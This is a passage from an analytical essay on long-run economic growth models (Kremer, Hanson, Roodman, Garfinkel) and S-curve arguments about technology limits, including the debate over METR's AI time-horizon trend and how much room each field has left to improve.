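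Starting from 1 billion people, that figure implies 95 years for the doubling to 2 billion, 48 years for the next and 24 for the one after that. World population went from 2 to 4 billion between about 1930 and 1974, close to what the formula gives. It then took until 2022 to reach 8 billion, twice as long as it should have. (In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and announced, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is in fact a little over eight billion.)

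Kremer knew that population growth had levelled off, and his full model accounts for it. People can have children only so fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Once people are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, so the model's population doesn't go to infinity. Anyone who cites Kremer to predict a coming explosion is using only the first half of his paper.

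Two quantities that both rise over time usually look related, so the fit to world population is not very strong evidence. Kremer replies that few economic variables rose at an ever faster rate, as population did, but he admits that an exponential function of the calendar year, chosen to fit the data, could replace population in his equation. A better test would compare separate worlds of different sizes.

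Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other from about 10,000 BC. This separation allows a rough test of whether more people produce more ideas. If they do, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus sailed. The Old World was the largest and had advanced furthest. The Americas came second, with cities and elaborate calendars. Australia was third, and Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24.

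Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been by 1500.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well, where it implies almost no growth, but the Americas had more than six times as many people as it predicts. The Old World is a worse problem. To match its density, Kremer had to make growth respond to population over six times as strongly as in his worldwide data, and at that strength the formula gives an infinite Old World population in the 1570s. Kremer suggests several possible reasons for the mismatch, including poor population figures and differences in land quality.

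The islands support the general claim that larger populations develop more technology, but not very strongly, because there are only four regions and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. Tasmania is also a disputed example, since Read argued that its simple tools suited the way people there got their food. The islands give little support to the precise law needed to forecast a date.

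### Hanson's next mode

Hanson's paper on growth modes describes the same history as a series of jumps. In his preferred model, the jumps to farming and to industry together multiplied the pace by about 36,000, or roughly 190 each. If a third jump were the same size, the doubling time would fall from the model's 6.3 years to 12 days. The paper's abstract also puts the next mode's doubling time in days.

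That number is sensitive to the starting point. If the industrial doubling time is a more realistic 20 years, the average jump shrinks to a factor of about 106, and another jump of that size would still give a doubling time of only ten weeks. But the calculation averages two jumps and assumes that a third will resemble them.

*A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson as saying that a dramatic change within the next century was "hard to escape" if growth comes in modes and the next transition is like the old ones. His forecast depends on both conditions because his model describes jumps without explaining what causes them. In the version that adds the modes together, foraging, farming and industry were all present in tiny amounts two million years ago, and each became visible when it outgrew the one before. Such a model can't show whether a fourth mode is already growing but still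 too small to notice.

### Roodman's random curve

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating curve but allowed for chance. He set out the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained it for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series for world output starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each per year, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. In simplified form, his equation is

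growth rate = s × Yᴮ + a constant + a random shock

where Y is world output. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to output, as it does with population in Kremer's simple model. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, so that each doubling of output makes the main term almost half as large again. Without the shocks, any B above zero eventually leads to infinity once growth has taken hold.

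The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague leaves the economy smaller, a smaller economy grows more slowly, and the next invention arrives later. Roodman ran the fitted model thousands of times to see what other histories it could produce. In a sample of twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BC in one and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. The historical record mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a good fit.

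He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but in his model, starting from output in 2019, the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

The range of 16 years covers uncertainty about the numbers in the equation. It doesn't cover uncertainty about whether the equation is right, or about which data to use, and changing the data can move the date much further:

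| Data used | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 |
| The same series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output figures, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World output since one million BC | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |
| Output per head since 10,000 BC | by 6600 BC |

Roodman says that his equation suits output better than population or income, so the last two rows are not serious predictions. In the first two rows, adding 19 years of data to a series that ended in 2000 moved the predicted date from 2031 to 2047. The date receded almost as fast as time passed, which is what we would expect if growth had stopped accelerating.

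Roodman found the same weakness in another way. For each date in the record, he fitted the model to only the earlier data and checked where the next figure fell in the model's predicted range. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the smooth curve predicted, and recent growth has been slower.

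Roodman still takes the curve seriously because he thinks economists have no good theory of why growth should be steady. Robert Solow's model, the best-known model of steady growth, produces that result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman drops that assumption. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Output rises to 4, because the economy has twice as much labour, capital and skills, and better technology makes them twice as productive. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so in the next generation each of the four rises from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Growth therefore speeds up, from fourfold in the first generation to ninefold in the second.

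This is a good argument against treating steady growth as a law of nature, but a weaker one for expecting another explosion, because the example assumes that rising output keeps increasing every input, including the number of people. In another simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output, and thinks his results suggest that the economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

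### Garfinkel's objection

All these curves depend on estimates of the world's population thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel concluded that most of the early ones are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Kremer took them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they had sometimes "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

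Other series depend on the same atlas. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on it for all his population estimates before 1500. DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes, Hanson adapted DeLong's series, and Roodman used McEvedy and Jones directly. The acceleration before 1500 in all three models therefore comes largely from one source.

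The acceleration within the farming era is especially sensitive to the choice of population estimates. Kremer's figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averages 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it. But Kremer's appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose midpoints are 300 million for the year 1 and 510 million for 1500. With the same starting figure, growth slows from 0.043% before the year 1 to 0.035% after it, mainly because the uncertain estimate for the year 1 is higher.

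Earlier population figures are less reliable. Hanson's estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for area and population density and got 9.65 million, about 19 times as many. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained a mistake. The recalculated total can hardly be right either, since it is more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC.

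Garfinkel accepts that growth is faster now than in the distant past. Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer that makes this hard to dispute. If income per head was $40,000 in 2000 and had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, and everyone would have starved. But this shows only that growth was once slower, and Garfinkel thinks a single transition, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola going back to the first farmers.

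He also doubts Kremer's explanation. From some reading on the history of agriculture, he suspects that innovation drove less of the growth before modern times than the model implies. And he found that the model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its key numbers is updated with more recent data.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to be very useful. But growth in that period was also unusually slow for a smooth curve, so discarding the figures removes evidence against the hyperbola as well as evidence for it. He added that a model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Since 1500, when the data improve, growth has sped up more gradually than a model with three fixed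 rates allows.

Garfinkel answered that this last point doesn't favor either view, because a transition that took several centuries would look like continuous acceleration to anyone who measured it while it was happening. That seems right, and it means the good data cover only one episode, which both views can explain.

Roodman made a different objection in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, meaning a B of 1. But a B of 0.55 also leads to infinity, only less abruptly, so evidence against exact proportion doesn't rule out a singularity. Separate jumps in growth don't rule one out either. If the economy doubles in days in Hanson's next growth mode, another jump could follow within days and bring a doubling time of seconds.

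But Roodman also finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes have already happened. In that case there is no curve to extrapolate, even though the past acceleration was real.

### The break around 1960

Alexander accepts that the curve broke. He thinks the loop between people and ideas stalled when birth rates fell around 1960, and that AI could restart it. He told Patel that "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he borrowed from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have no population bottleneck, so the trend from before 1960 could resume. But he called such historical hyperbolas "kind of theoretical".

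The half of the loop that ran through births has stopped. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and, as Roodman notes, has since fallen by half. Wars and epidemics didn't cause the fall. Kremer attributes it to rising incomes, as his full model predicts. Before modern times, extra output mostly fed extra people, but it no longer does.

The claim that technology stopped speeding up because population growth slowed is an inference, and the simple model doesn't support it. In that model, the growth rate of technology depends on the number of people, not on how fast that number is rising. The world has about 2.7 times as many people as in 1960, so technology should be improving about 2.7 times as fast, but no such speedup has happened.

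Jones's version does better. When φ is below 1, population has to keep growing to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, technology's growth rate is proportional to population's, so slower population growth means slower progress. But the effect should be gradual, and Kremer expected technology to keep speeding up for a while after population growth peaked. Bloom and colleagues also measured a 23-fold rise in American research effort, which far outpaced population but didn't raise the growth rate. Fewer births therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the increasing difficulty of research must account for much of it.

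Some evidence suggests that population matters as much as Alexander thinks. Kremer considered a model in which existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more and population plays no part. To match the long record, φ would have to be about 4, so a doubling of technology like the one after the Second World War would have made its growth eight times as fast, which clearly didn't happen. Roots of Progress describes several other loops that could drive acceleration, such as wealth paying for research and better science producing better instruments. These loops kept running after 1960, but growth still didn't speed up. Perhaps they were never strong enough without a growing supply of people, as Alexander's account suggests, or perhaps progress was slowing for reasons that more researchers wouldn't fix.

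The claim that AI can restore the loop assumes that AI workers will be able to do what human researchers do. It also requires the number of AI workers to keep rising. Suppose AI increased the number of researchers tenfold and the number then stayed at that level. Technology would at first grow ten times as fast. With Kremer's φ of 0.4, growth would return to its old rate only after technology had improved about 46-fold. If instead each doubling of technology made the next gain eight times as hard, growth would return to its old rate once technology had slightly more than doubled.

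For a lasting acceleration, extra output would have to pay for more computers, which would run more AI workers, who would raise output again. This loop could turn much faster than the old one because AI workers don't need twenty years to grow up. But for the same reason, Alexander can't simply expect the trend from before 1960 to continue, since its speed depended on how quickly people had children and how inventive each person was. AI workers would multiply at a different rate and might be more or less inventive, so even if the loop starts again, Roodman's date of 2047 can't be used to predict when it would lead to an explosion.

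## S-curves in single technologies

If research is close to a ceiling, AI can't speed it up for long, even by restarting the loop between workers and ideas. People who raise this objection are usually thinking of a single technology that improved quickly for decades and then stopped.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

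Here y is the level of the technology at time t, K is the ceiling and e is a constant, about 2.718. The growth rate at the very start, when the ceiling is still far off, is r. The turning point, m, is the moment when the technology reaches half of K. Before then each year adds more than the last, and afterwards each year adds less. The percentage growth rate falls the whole way:

growth rate = r × (1 − y ÷ K)

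Suppose r, the growth rate of a technology far below its ceiling, is 10% a year, and two technologies stand at the same level today. One is at 1% of its ceiling and grows by 9.9% a year. The other is at 0.01% of its ceiling and grows by 9.999%. The second will end up a hundred times higher, yet today's growth rates differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Real measurements are far too noisy to detect that difference.

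Warning of the slowdown comes late. When a technology reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 90% of the initial value, r, and the turning point is just over three of the original doubling times away. That leaves about 30 years' warning if the technology initially doubled every ten years, and about a year if it doubled every four months.

### Airspeed

The official airspeed record covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power.

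| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | Propeller | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

The speed record for propeller planes was already growing more slowly, in percentage terms, well before jets arrived. It doubled about every three years up to 1913 and about every 14 years after that. Propellers limited further gains because their tips move faster than the plane itself, and as the tips approach the speed of sound they meet much more drag and give less thrust. In 1989 a heavily modified piston-engined fighter reached 850 km/h, only 13% more than the record from fifty years earlier.

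Jets removed that obstacle, and between 1945 and 1965 the record doubled about every 11 years. The record set in 1976 still stands. If the earlier trend had continued, planes would have reached about 130,000 km/h by 2025, more than three times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

In his post on sigmoids at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses airspeed as his own example of a technology that flattened. He counts three or four generations of engines and puts the limit of the last, the ramjet, at about 3,500 km/h, after which nobody had the will to pay for anything better. (The SR-71's engines were really turbojets that sent some of the air around their core at high speed, so they worked partly like ramjets.)

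Money and demand seem to have mattered more than physics. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, which is twice the record speed, but it doesn't count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Flying fast is expensive because air friction heats a plane's skin so much that Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mainly out of titanium. Satellites could also do much of the SR-71's work, which was photographing other countries. An engineer in 1965 who understood jets perfectly could still have failed to predict the flattening, because it depended on what governments would want to buy.

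### Light per watt

The efficiency of lighting has a known physical limit. Lumens measure light weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is greatest for a particular green. A lamp that turned all its electricity into that green would give 683 lumens per watt, the most any lamp can give. White light includes colours that the eye sees less well, so its limit is lower. The physicist Thomas Murphy calculated in 2012 that it lies between 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending on how natural the colours have to look.

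*Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (William Nordhaus, 1996) gives a history of lighting efficiency. A tallow candle produced less than 0.1 lumens per watt, Edison's lamp of 1883 produced 2.6, and an ordinary filament bulb in 1990 produced about 14. The efficiency of filament bulbs levelled off there because they give off most of their energy as heat, and a hotter filament would give more light but burn out sooner. Compact fluorescent lamps reached 68 lumens per watt by 1992, and the best household LED bulbs now produce about 210.

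Light per watt doubled more than eleven times between the candle and the LED. White light has less than one doubling left, because twice the LED's 210 lumens per watt would be 420, which is above the physical limit. No future invention can get around this, so lighting supports the sceptic's case much better than airspeed does. However, the limit applies only to light per watt. Manufacturers can keep making lamps cheaper, and cheaper electricity would lower the price of light even if lamps stayed the same.

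### Do most technologies follow an S-curve?

Airspeed and lighting are famous examples, and famous examples tend to fit an S-curve better than most. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked for S-curves more systematically in 14 technologies used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and went flat again, rather than following an S-curve. The performance paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed.

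This makes a ceiling hard to spot, because a technology between jumps looks just like one that has stopped improving for good. Sood and Tellis warned that a manager who believes in S-curves might give up on a technology too early.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested forecasting formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, performed best. A general version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. Neither law includes a limit to improvement, and the two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too.

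In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond calculated how far off such forecasts should be. They modeled each technology's cost as a trend with random shocks that have lasting effects, so likely errors grow the further ahead one forecasts. Past forecasts for 53 technologies missed by about as much as this model predicts.

Extending the recent percentage trend, with a wide margin of error, is a reasonable way to forecast a decade or so ahead. But Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement, and people seldom keep collecting data on a technology that has stalled. Both facts make trends look more durable than they are. These studies also test only whether improvement continues at its old pace, while AI 2027's forecast requires it to speed up.

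### Stacked S-curves

Aircraft engines went through a series of S-curves like those Kurzweil relies on. His favourite example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then chips, while the price of a calculation kept falling.

If the technologies multiply each other's effects, their growth rates roughly add up, so five technologies that each improve by 2% a year give about 10%. When one flattens, the total drops to 8%, and when a second does, to 6%. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, prove a version of this for a fixed list of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product of the curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each one flattens, and levels off after the last.

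So the overall pace holds up only if new components arrive about as fast as old ones run out. The fact that every exponential is made of S-curves isn't in itself a reason to expect a slowdown, because it was also true during the decades when computing kept improving. Those decades don't guarantee that another curve will follow, either.

Nails stopped getting cheaper when no new manufacturing method arrived to start another S-curve. The economist Daniel Sichel traced their price back to 1695. Machines that cut nails from iron plate replaced blacksmiths, and machines that made them from steel wire later replaced those. By the middle of the twentieth century, the price had fallen about tenfold relative to other goods, and it has risen somewhat since. In aviation, rockets were the next curve, but almost nobody needed to fly that fast.

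People will pay more for the next S-curve in AI than for the next one in nails. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* mentions hundreds of billions of dollars spent on data centres and chips. Progress in AI is therefore unlikely to flatten for lack of demand for now, though it could still flatten if there are no new ideas to find.

### The fight over METR's chart

The argument about S-curves and AI has mostly been about one chart, which shows each model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and the horizon measures their difficulty rather than how long the AI takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

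In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that led the field at release, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

That date implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was at roughly 100 minutes at its turning point in June, it would level off at roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

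The S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but the test was biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to keep errors in minutes small, while METR had minimised errors in percentage terms. When errors are measured in minutes, the early models barely affect the result, because their horizons were so short. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

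They also tried a stacked version, in which an AI's ability is the product of its basic language skills and its training in step-by-step reasoning. In this version, the basic skills passed their turning point in November 2024, but reasoning wouldn't reach its turning point until June 2026. They wrote that they were offering a plausible alternative and that continued exponential growth was plausible too. The title became more definite, however, when the paper went to the 2026 ICML conference as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

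METR objects to such fits because, as the formula implies, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. New models soon gave the fits a harder test.

| Model | METR published its horizon | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit | November 2025 | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours |
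| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The paper left out Opus 4.5, whose estimate was already above the ceiling seven weeks before the paper's date. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 110 minutes to 21 hours (METR, 2026), and METR later revised it from 4.8 hours to 5.3. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its range as 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was well above 200 minutes. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) reports roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which was as far as METR's tasks could measure.

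Alexander ranked the Pennsylvania paper first in what he called a hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids. The World Energy Outlook came second for repeatedly predicting that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and the United Nations came third for repeatedly predicting the same of falling birth rates. All three predicted the flattening too early. Many people have made the opposite mistake, including anyone who expected in 1965 that the airspeed trend would continue.

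In November, METR replaced its task list with a harder one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours, about eight times the ceiling that the February curve implied.

This refutes that curve. Changing the tasks does change the measured horizons, but METR's previous update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, far less than eightfold. Possible errors in the human times behind the chart don't help the curve much either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that such errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. An error that shifted all the horizons together would also shift the curve's ceiling with them.

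The stacked version has held up better, since it allowed for fast growth until the middle of 2026. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would also fit every reading so far about as well as an exponential does, because 27 hours is under 3% of that ceiling. METR's figures show that AI progress hadn't flattened by November 2026, but they can't show how much further it will go.

It is also unclear how much AI ability improves with each doubling on this chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AIs as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further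 and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially or flattening. The same problem applies to measuring technology in general.

AI progress also varies with the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in the November update. In one, AIs designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, AIs graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train AIs on millions of checked attempts.

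Everyday work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from the companies' own data that AIs succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Even this data doesn't show a plateau. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which means the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

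### How long does an unexplained trend last?

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't, he proposes a rule of thumb often called Lindy's law: a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. He therefore estimates that the trend will last another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

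He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, and the seven years so far are more than 7/9 of its life. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

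In general, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of T ÷ (T + s) of lasting at least s more. This is the Pareto distribution that Alexander mentions, with its exponent set to 1. Setting s equal to T gives 50%, so his seven years is the median. (He says "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last almost forever.)

The answer depends on what counts as the trend. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance that it ends within two years to 18%. METR reported in its January update that horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, much faster than before. If that pace is the trend, it was less than two and a half years old in May 2026, and the chance that it ends within two years is about 45%.

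The assumption that the moment is random is also doubtful. Once a trend becomes conspicuous, people start arguing about whether it will last, and many trends become conspicuous late.

Past technologies show how limited the rule is. When Moore's law was seven years old, the rule gave it a 14% chance of lasting 50 years, but according to The Indian Express it held for longer than that. Airspeed records rose for 70 years. Until 1941, someone applying the rule every year would have underestimated how much longer the rise would last, and after that they would have overestimated it. The rule predicts the longest continuation just before a trend ends, because that is when the trend is oldest. In 1976, when the last airspeed record was set, the rule gave even odds that speeds would still be rising in 2046.

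Still, it is a fair answer to someone who says that AI must be about to flatten merely because everything flattens. Not knowing when the trend will end is no reason to expect it to end within two years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for those two years, they would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is well over a year of full-time work.

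## How close technology as a whole is to its limits

A single technology can stop improving without slowing progress overall if others take over. The S-curve objection is much more serious if most of the important technologies are near their ceilings. In that case, the thousandfold rise since the Paleolithic was the steep part of a single S-curve that is now flattening. AI might then be as good at research as anyone hopes and still achieve little, because people would already have invented most of what is worth inventing.

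Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, finds that major milestones from fire to AI have arrived at a pace that matches the slope of a logistic curve, which rises to a peak and then falls. Modis, a long-running critic of Kurzweil, has argued for such a curve since at least 2002, and he thinks the flow of new technology may soon begin to slow. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, also sees the long acceleration as approaching a turning point, after which the pace will decline.

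But the early part of an S-curve is very weak evidence of where the curve will end, in history as well as in aircraft. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the milestones in Modis's 2002 study fit either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. Modis preferred the logistic curve. He also had to assume that every milestone was equally important.

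In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner estimated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. That would put it at about 92% now. Bailey reports in *Creative Accounting* (2005) that Huebner used a list of 7,200 innovations and the number of American patents per head. Patents per head peaked in 1915 and fell by half by 1985, but recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999, which counts against a theory of permanent decline.

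Huebner also divided the number of innovations by world population, which grew nearly fivefold between 1873, when he thought the rate peaked, and 2005. His rate could therefore have fallen by almost 80% even if the number of innovations each year had stayed the same. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators were becoming a smaller share of the world's people. If so, the decline isn't evidence that inventions are running out.

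### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon argues more concretely, in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), that many of the greatest improvements in daily life can't be repeated. In 1885 the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended this work, which could happen only once. Travel got faster from the first railways until the Boeing 707 arrived in 1958, but airliners now fly slightly slower than the 707 did, to save fuel.

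Gordon traces most of these gains to inventions made between 1870 and 1900, including electric light and the internal combustion engine. He thinks these inventions largely caused the fast growth in American productivity from 1890 to 1972, and that computers brought only a short revival from 1996 to 2004. By his figures, income per head in the leading economy tripled in the five centuries after 1300, and later doubled in only 28 years, from 1929 to 1957. He suggests that the next doubling, counting from 2007, could take about a century. He later called the years from 1870 to 1970 "unrepeatable because so many of its achievements could happen only once," as quoted in the New York Review of Books.

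*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were installing electric light. Once everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher, but the light bulb no longer added to its growth.

However, every great invention happens only once, and new ones have still followed, as the steam engine followed the domestication of wheat. Gordon's examples show that future gains must come from new sources, but not that those sources have run out. His forecast of very slow growth also relies on what he calls headwinds, such as demography and debt, which are not limits on technology.

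The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that American productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average in the 2020s, up from 1.1% in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson thinks the 2025 figures show the benefits of AI beginning to arrive, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, written by one of his colleagues. Bove (2026) reports that by many measures productivity growth had barely changed in recent years, and that it slowed in early 2026. The bet runs until the end of 2029.

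### Vinding's case

The writer Magnus Vinding adds evidence that growth is already slowing. In *The future of growth* (2017), he notes that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965, has doubled three times since, and now grows by only about 3% a year. For most of history, growth was faster after three doublings. He thinks growth may have peaked for good between about 1960 and 1980. He also agrees with Gordon that many gains can't be repeated, and points to machines, such as electric motors, that can hardly become more efficient.

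Murphy, the physicist who calculated the limit for white light, found that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, people would have to cover all of Earth's land with solar panels in less than 350 years. In about 1,350 years, they would need the sun's entire output. Hanson similarly calculated that after 3,000 years of economic growth at the current rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support as much economic activity as one person does today.

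These calculations show that growth can't continue at its present percentage rate for more than a few thousand years. That is a short time in the life of a civilisation, but too long to affect a forecast for the next decade. The limits would matter much sooner if growth sped up. Hanson's 3,000 years contain 200 doublings of 15 years each. Vinding notes that Hanson thinks the economy might come to double every 15 days, and at that rate 200 doublings would take about eight years.

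The recent slowdown is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because slower population growth could have caused it even if every limit were still far away. Vinding himself says the slowdown may be temporary and that growth could later rise well above its 1960s rate.

### How much room is left in each field?

Some technologies are close to a physical limit, while others are far from one. The table shows how many more times each measure could double or, for messages, how many more times the delay could halve.

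| Measure | Best or typical now | Known limit | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat turned into work, gas power station | 64% | about 85% | 0.4 |
| Electricity turned into motion, large motor | over 95% | 100% | under 0.1 |
| White light per watt, household LED | 210 lumens | 250 to 370 lumens | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Sunlight turned into electricity, silicon cell | about 28% | about 29% | under 0.1 |
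| Concentrated sunlight turned into electricity, layered cell | about 48% | about 87% | 0.9 |
| Delay of a message from London to New York | 0.03 seconds | 0.019 seconds | 0.7 |
| Speed of an airliner | 900 km/h | about 28,000 km/h | 5 |
| Computation per joule | 10¹³ operations | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations | 21 |
| American life expectancy | 79 years | none known | unknown |

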